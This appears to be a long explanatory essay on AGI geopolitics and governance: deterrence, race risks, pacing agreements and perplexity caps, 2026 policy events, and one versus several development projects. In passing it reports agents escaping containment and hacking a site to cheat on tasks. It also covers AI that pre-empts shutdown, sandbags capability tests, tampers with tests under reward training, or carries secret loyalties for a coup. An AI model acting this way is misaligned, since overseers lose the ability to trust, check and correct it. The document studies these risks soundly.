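The defender could also respond, often without AGI of its own. It could add decoys, keep more bombers in the air or choose routes at random. If submarines became easy to detect at sea, it could move them into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces couldn't follow. Against a cyberattack, it could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. An attacker that disabled those systems would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored control.

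Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably or hide among decoys, and a country could deliver a bomb without a missile, by smuggling it in along drug traffickers' routes or sending it into a port on an underwater drone. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

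If Fearon is right, AGI would give a country much less power over its nuclear rivals than its wealth would suggest. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He sees conflict between nuclear powers as more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can win. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even a 100-fold income gap, as in RAND's economic model, wouldn't necessarily make a nuclear-armed country less dangerous to invade.

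Fearon expects AGI to affect conventional war. It could help a country seize territory that a nuclear rival didn't consider vital. But he guesses that better targeting would favour defenders, because attackers are exposed when they cross open ground. He worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. Fearon had anticipated this kind of argument. He says that if we allow superintelligence any power consistent with physics, we can invent endless threats that no policy can answer. He therefore prefers to ask what a superintelligence couldn't do, such as predict a general's private coin flip.

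His argument seems strong against a sudden and certain victory, but it is weaker if one side gets years to prepare. Decoys and new submarines take time to build, so a leader with robot factories might build a system for tracking submarines before its rival could adapt. The rival might also adapt first, since a decoy can be much cheaper than the sensors needed to recognise it.

Even if a disarming strike could never work, the fear of one would be dangerous, because a state that doubted that its weapons would survive might fire them early in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state losing ground might automate its launch decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system, which was designed to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed its leaders.

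### Whether faster development would be safer

A second reason for war in Fearon's 1995 article is that rivals can disagree about who would win and have reasons to hide what they know. AI could make this worse, because nobody can count AI capabilities from a satellite the way they count missile silos. A country might also enter a war without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems.

Sarah Kreps argues for faster development because of this kind of uncertainty. In an essay for Perry World House, she writes that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know it is coming but can't judge one another's progress. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for mistakes. Governments could then use AGI to predict how a rival would react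 to sanctions or a blockade, and compare simulations by using common formats.

Kreps assumes that governments can see test results, computing power and other signs of progress. A race gives developers reasons to hide this information, as Anthropic did when it redacted evidence that could help competitors. Kreps accepts that an open country could be at a disadvantage if its rival stayed secretive. Her argument also doesn't solve the commitment problem, because in the bargaining example the follower attacks even though both sides know all the numbers. Faster progress could make the coming shift in power larger and more obvious.

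Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion in the same volume. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop hotlines and ideas about deterrence, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Mueller doubts that wars start by accident, because the historical record suggests that leaders choose them, but that record comes almost entirely from wars in which people had time to choose.

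Inspectors usually can't tell military AI from civilian AI without seeing secrets that no government wants to share. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easier to recognise by giving them distinctive hardware or digital watermarks. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but they later put the missiles in remote underground silos, which made the two easy to tell apart.

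This could reduce suspicion about particular weapons, but it would do less to reassure a government that feared AGI itself, because a civilian system that automated research could shift the balance of power before anyone put it in a weapon.

### Riding out a rival's lead

A state that fears a rival's AGI could also prepare to live with it. In a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States do this through an "AGI Rideout" strategy, which they don't present as a way to win the race. The idea draws on the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear forces could survive, or "ride out", a first strike had less reason to fire early. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change.

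In the bargaining example, if such preparations kept the follower's chance of winning at 40% instead of letting it fall to 10%, the follower would no longer gain by attacking, and the leader would gain less by getting AGI first. Neither side would need to know exactly how far the other's research had progressed.

This strategy conflicts with MAIM, which relies on AI projects remaining easy to sabotage. Mueller explains the conflict in his essay for Perry World House. A state can prevent attacks on its AI development by protecting its projects, threatening to retaliate or reassuring its rivals, but it can't make its datacentres as safe as possible while also leaving them exposed to reassure those rivals.

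Each approach has a weakness. Protection is expensive, and attackers can look for whatever the defender has missed. It is hard to threaten retaliation for a covert attack, and a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy better ones. Reassurance works slowly, because governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Mueller recommends reducing obvious weaknesses and getting better at tracing covert attacks, neither of which threatens anyone. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring, although AI companies have financial reasons to exaggerate it.

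Riding out a rival's lead seems safer than sabotage if AGI brings large but manageable advantages. Riding it out would fail if superintelligence quickly produced weapons that preparation could not counter. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM for that case, so the choice between the two strategies depends heavily on whether Fearon is right about countermeasures.

### Three risks of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence runs three risks. It could lose the race, it could provoke a war, and humanity could lose control of the winning AI. Arms races have always carried the first two risks. Because of the third, a country could win the race without a war and still be worse off than if nobody had raced.

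Racing makes the third risk worse by encouraging developers to neglect safety, as the models in the previous section suggest. Rendall and colleagues also describe a conflict between people and AI that resembles the one between rival states. People might want to shut down an AI before it became too powerful, and the AI might expect this and act first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, not necessarily superintelligent, would emerge by 2043.

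The three risks undermine Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a lead and then use part of that lead for safety. The plan depends on China not attacking while the lead grows, on the United States then being able to make China accept its terms, and on an American government choosing to use the lead for safety. If China does attack, the race may cause the war that the lead was supposed to prevent.

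Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race and little public sign that Beijing is trying to build it first. Public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, but wrongly assuming that China is racing could also do harm. If American leaders act on that assumption, China may conclude that it has to race.

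Their most modest proposal is for countries to publish methods that would help others keep control of a superintelligence. This doesn't depend on trust, because no country gains if a rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This made an accidental or rogue launch less likely without making either side's weapons less effective against the other.

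## How developers and governments could agree to slow down

Countries can share safety methods without slowing down, but many people inside the AI companies now think more is needed. They favour pacing, which means limiting the speed of frontier AI development by agreement or by law. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American developers all said they supported a slowdown, but they haven't agreed on what to limit, who should check compliance or what should happen to a company that cheats.

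A workable agreement needs a quantity to limit, a way to observe it, a penalty for cheating and a rule for outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has all four. It caps the production of certain chemicals, makes countries report how much they produce, lets members suspend a violator's privileges and restricts trade in the chemicals with countries that don't join. AI development has no measure as obvious as tonnes of chemicals produced.

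### What to limit and how to evade the limit

| Limit | What inspectors would measure | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations that go into one model | Hide a smaller run and use better algorithms |
| Capability | Scores on tests | Make the model do badly on purpose |
| Research compute | Share of chips that work on improving AI | Relabel research as something else |
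| Waiting period | Time before a new model helps with research | Split one big improvement into many small ones |

Large training runs are hard to hide. By the earlier estimate, training Grok 4 would take about 140 million chip-hours, so finishing in three months would take about 65,000 Nvidia B300 chips. At roughly two kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 130 megawatts, as much as a small city. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole run. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of the run and check whether the results matched the snapshots.

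A fixed cap on training compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the training compute, so even a cap set at 1/50 of Grok 4's level would have allowed it. That run would need only about 750 chips for three months, few enough that they could fit in an ordinary building.

A limit on capability avoids this problem because it applies however efficiently a developer trains. A rule might forbid models that can break into a well-defended company network. But developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and they can get a low score on a capability test by teaching the model to fail. To detect this, auditors would need enough access to train the model further and see whether the missing ability came back.

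Governments could also limit research that makes AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's chips used for this research. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In the paper's illustration, a company cuts the share used for capability research from 64% to about 20% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to about 51%. If customers wanted the extra capacity, the company could earn more while its research slowed, so the cap would hurt the company less than a halt.

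Most of the arguments would be over what counts as capability research, because a company could call an experiment safety work or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count too much as capability research than too little, and would mostly ignore work that needs few chips. They point out that a rule could count everything an AI company does. Companies couldn't get round that rule by relabelling their work, but it would also restrict safety research and customers' access to their products.

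A waiting period is meant to slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. After training a model, a developer would have to wait a set number of days before using it to improve later models. Inspectors would have to know when training ended and which model the developer's researchers and agents were using. They would also need a rule for deciding when an improvement was large enough to require a new waiting period.

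### Penalties and outsiders

A government can fine a company or stop it from selling a model. Countries have fewer ways to punish each other for breaking an agreement. They can impose sanctions, cut off chip supplies or start racing again, and some might threaten sabotage. A threat to race again deters a country from cheating only if the others would notice in time.

An agreement also has to deal with those who never sign. Members could refuse to sell them chips and chipmaking machines, as the United States already does to some extent with China. Members could also exempt small developers until their models approached the limit. Open-weight models are harder to control, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep training it.

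### Why companies can't simply make a deal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat the deal like an agreement among oil companies to pump less oil. Courts hold the most obvious agreements to limit output illegal without weighing their benefits. Companies can face criminal charges, and customers who sue can win three times their losses.

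A good motive is a weak defence in US antitrust cases. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry wanting an exception should ask Congress for one.

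Each company can still slow down on its own and hope that others follow, and companies can lobby together for a law. They can also write technical standards, which courts usually judge by weighing harms against benefits. The Defense Production Act, a national security law from 1950, lets the government approve voluntary agreements and give participants a defence against antitrust claims. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That is true of whatever OpenAI does alone, but a joint promise to hold back products is legally riskier, which may be one reason the companies have announced separate measures and asked for legislation.

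### The calls of July and September 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. The signatories argued that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means for a coordinated slowdown. They didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately.

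Events over the summer made a slowdown agreement more urgent. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to cheat on their tasks. In September, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

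On September 12, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He expected progress to seem fast even with the slowdown. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, had opposed the idea two days earlier.

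Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. Democratic governments and the industry would then control the pace of development together. Finally, the United States would seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

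### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's plan for a law

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and later stages teach it to be useful. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

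Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. As an experiment, it won't use a new frontier model for capability research until 14 days after training it.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. The government could also block the training or use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly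 because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### OpenAI's limits and what perplexity measures

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that AI should give people more power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to build it and to limit it. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

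OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

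A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. If it always gives the correct token a 25% chance, its perplexity is 4, equivalent to choosing between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data, so perplexity is a useful measure of progress.

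Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on November 22, although they let competitors see where the company stands. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the point at which OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%. Yet the models became far more capable, so inspectors would need to measure perplexity very precisely.

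OpenAI's proposal leaves out most of what an agreement needs. Its first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In an interview published on December 7, Pachocki repeated that developers must set a stopping point.

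### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praises loss as a research tool and offers to work on shared measures, but finds drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Each company currently tests its models on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. Tidy, repetitive code is easier to predict than messy code, so a company with tidier code would seem to have a better model.

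Perplexity also does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for outputs that score well. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. This is a serious objection, because training by reward can teach a programming system to tamper with its tests.

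In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, ability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall. A cap might therefore slow progress by half at most. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models, and companies might put much more effort into other methods if they couldn't improve pretraining.

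A company could also cheat on a rule against models that predict text too well. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. It would pass the rule but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, or struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

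Larsen and colleagues worry most about what happens when a cap ends. If companies kept inventing better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use, they would build up an overhang of unused progress. A company that broke the agreement could use all of it at once, and a thief could give it to a rival. They would still welcome the cap, because it would give people more time and because a third party could fairly easily make a shared test and improve the rules later.

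### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic hasn't stopped its research, so its staff can keep improving algorithms while pretraining is on hold.

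A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to superintelligence (ASI) on the AI Futures Project's model of an intelligence explosion. The delay is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

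| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Lifland | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | 2 months to fully automated AI research |
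| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | 1 year to an intelligence explosion |

These figures aren't independent, since they all come from the AI Futures Project or its model. Lifland also made generous assumptions about the longer wait, for example that it would start in January and apply to every small improvement. Even so, the estimates suggest that limiting the inputs to research would slow development far more than postponing one training run.

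Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the two-to-three-day estimate, since Anthropic may be giving up a large part of its lead while barely delaying the date when somebody builds dangerous AI. An agreement is supposed to solve this problem. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much more critical, comparing the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

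### Whether the companies can be trusted, and the fear of China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. A large developer can afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than a newcomer, and a limit on further progress could preserve the companies' current ranking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition worsens the risks, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

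Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit well with the charge that his company wants rules mainly for its own protection. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. But even a sincere company can write rules that happen to suit it, so people who don't work for AI companies should write the details.

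The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei on both points but objects to his theory of a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows others that responsible practices are possible. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic can lead by example only by racing towards superintelligence, which makes everyone else race too. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, even if they are much better than other companies'.

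Other critics fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. The best Chinese models are only some months behind, so a one-year delay that applied only to American companies could erase their lead. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls to hold China back. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares this slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

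Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, longer than any American lead could last. He would instead have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. The plan is more consistent than a short national slowdown, but it requires the United States to stop first, with no assurance that China will do the same.

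### What governments are doing

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals from members of the US Congress, none of which has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test frontier models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
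| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended harm and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest thing to a law on pacing, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder was also mid-2028. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, as Parekh notes, but Trump pushed back against the September calls and could veto a bill.

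The US government can already stop a developer from releasing a model. In June, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Blocking releases doesn't amount to pacing development, because a company can still use an unreleased model for research.

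After a summit with China in September, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control. The incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit AI development.

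In September, Amodei suggested what the two countries could agree on, starting with the easiest. They could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. This order makes sense because neither side would give up much power by accepting the ban, while a speed limit would affect what each most wants from AI.

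Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Independent checks could make a later limit easier to verify, but the compact has no announced cap on capability or speed.

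The strictest proposals would halt the development of superintelligence by treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 calculations, about one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used. Members would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. The cap is so low because algorithms keep improving, and the research ban is meant to slow that improvement. The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors would find research much harder to detect than a datacentre. The draft acknowledges that the political will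 for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

Lifland would accept either this treaty or the decade-long slowdown that the AI Futures Project proposes. The choice between them depends partly on whether inspectors could control gradual progress. A complete halt is easier to define, but governments would have to maintain it while the economic benefits of breaking it grew.

### What is binding and verifiable now

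No law or treaty in force limits how fast frontier AI may improve. California and the European Union have binding rules for frontier developers, but these mainly concern how companies manage and disclose risks. Anthropic could end its 14-day wait at any time, and OpenAI hasn't yet set a limit for itself.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts pretraining or which model its researchers are using. Evaluators embedded in the company could check both. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages other companies to do the same. The evaluators' value depends on whether they can publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence shows that this isn't guaranteed.

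Even this much checking doesn't exist between the United States and China. Spies and satellites can locate large datacentres, but they can't easily tell whether a datacentre is training a model or running a chatbot for millions of people. An agreement would need inspectors or trusted records from the chips themselves, and engineers would have to build and test such a system before a crisis made it urgent.

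Forecasters from the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay by at least a year the arrival of AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Oscar published the result on December 8 in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

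## One joint AGI project or several

Governments could merge the developers into one project instead of policing an agreement between them. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, in which the US government brought scientists and factories together during the Second World War to build the atomic bomb. A single project would have no domestic rivals to race against, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch. It would also put an extremely powerful technology under one management.

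### What a merger would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged all their AGI development. The rough research note, updated in March 2025, covers racing among Western developers, racing with China, security and the concentration of power.

A merger should reduce domestic racing, since the companies would no longer be rivals. In the race model described earlier, extra teams usually raise the risk of disaster. Separate projects also create more chances for a serious mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of an AI, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did. A merger would probably lower the risk by less than this suggests, because companies that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes.

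Forethought expects a single project to reduce domestic racing, but maybe not by much, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products. The argument that regulation could slow separate companies has weakened since Forethought made it. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and Congress hasn't passed any of the main bills on frontier AI.

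A joint American project could either ease or intensify the race with China. If American developers pooled their chips, they might extend their lead, which would let them slow down later, when AI became more dangerous. But China could respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI and China is 32 months away. If a merger makes American progress 25% faster, the United States gets there in about 19 months, and its lead grows from 8 months to 13. If China then speeds up by 25% too, it needs about 26 months, and the American lead shrinks to about 6 months, less than the original 8.

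A merger might also slow the United States down, through bureaucracy, less innovation or a hostile response such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it hard to pause, even with a large lead. Forethought considers the overall effect unclear, but guesses that a merger would intensify the race with China.

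It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer security systems to breach and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, so China might attack it earlier and harder. If the project grew larger than all the separate companies combined, spies would have more employees to recruit and more buildings to enter. Instead of merging the companies, the government could provide strong security to several of them, or require it. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal a model and would have even more reason to try.

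A merger would clearly concentrate power, though how much is uncertain. A company with rivals has to sell good AI cheaply or lose its customers, while a single project could keep its best models for itself. The project would have no competitor with both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also become closer to the government, because a president has time to deal with one project in much more detail than with five.

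The project's founders could try to prevent this, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and by banning the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a government can reverse a rule more easily than it can recreate competition. Forethought hasn't seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring such rules.

Forethought is very unsure whether merging would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on how likely a misaligned AI is to take over. Forethought puts the risk of doom from misalignment below 10%, but someone who put it at 50% might accept a much greater concentration of power in return for a slower, safer project. The guess could also be wrong if only one project could be made secure, or if China had too few chips to respond. Forethought expects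 the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than the number of projects.

Forethought disputes the view that rising training costs make a merger inevitable. It argues that there is room for a second developer whenever AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments could also limit how far the leading developer pulls ahead, for instance by making it sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

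### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the state running. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse. In the most open of the three ways they describe, a head of state makes the government's and the army's AI systems personally loyal, then dismisses the officials and officers who object. Each step might look like ordinary automation until very few people were left whose refusal would matter.

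The second way is a secret loyalty. A senior person at a developer could train a model to serve them but behave normally in tests. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Armies might eventually buy robots that would obey the plotter on a chosen day. The third way is exclusive access. A few people who controlled the best AI could run millions of copies as hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while nobody else had anything comparable.

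Having several independent developers would make all three harder. An army that bought its AI from three companies could use one company's models to check another's, and a plotter would have to corrupt more than one supplier. Competing companies also have a commercial reason to sell their best models, which makes exclusive access harder to keep. But more developers means more executives who might attempt a coup. And if one company were far ahead, its rivals' models might be too weak to find a hidden loyalty or resist an attack.

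Having several developers also makes it easier for a government to get round a refusal, because it can go to another developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes a feud of almost a year between the Trump administration and Anthropic, which began when the company insisted on safeguards for military uses of Claude. If there were only one project, its refusal could block the government completely, but a national project probably wouldn't be independent enough to refuse.

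Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend protections that would help whether there is one developer or several. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and let outside experts search them for secret loyalties. Governments could give several branches of the state access to strong AI, so that a legislature or a court wasn't helpless against the executive.

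### Who would own a joint project

A joint project doesn't have to belong to one country. Some proposals are modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments run together, and others on Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping development in companies but letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them.

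| Design | Owner | Funding | Who votes | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | Taxes | Nobody outside that country | Whoever the government allows |
| Multinational consortium | Member governments | Members' contributions | Member governments | Members, who share the benefits |
| CERN model | Member governments | Contributions based on national income | Each country has one vote | Members |
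| Intelsat model | Countries and other investors | Investment by members | Countries, by size of investment | Members, and other countries that follow the rules |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Private and public investors | Shareholders, within the host country's laws | Customers, unless the host country objects |

A national project would fail if its government escaped democratic control or provoked its rivals into an attack. Secrecy makes the loss of democratic control more likely. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. An American project would also exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership, so other powerful countries would have a strong reason to build their own.

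A consortium would give some of those countries a share. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban advanced AI development outside it, so the plan would fail if a capable country stayed out or cheated.

A body modelled on CERN would have the same weakness, because it wouldn't stop companies or governments from running rival projects. It would also have trouble keeping secrets. CERN can employ physicists from all over the world because it publishes its results, but a spy at an AGI project could copy the model before anyone had made it safe. Bostrom also doubts that such a body could keep up with private companies.

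### An Intelsat for AGI

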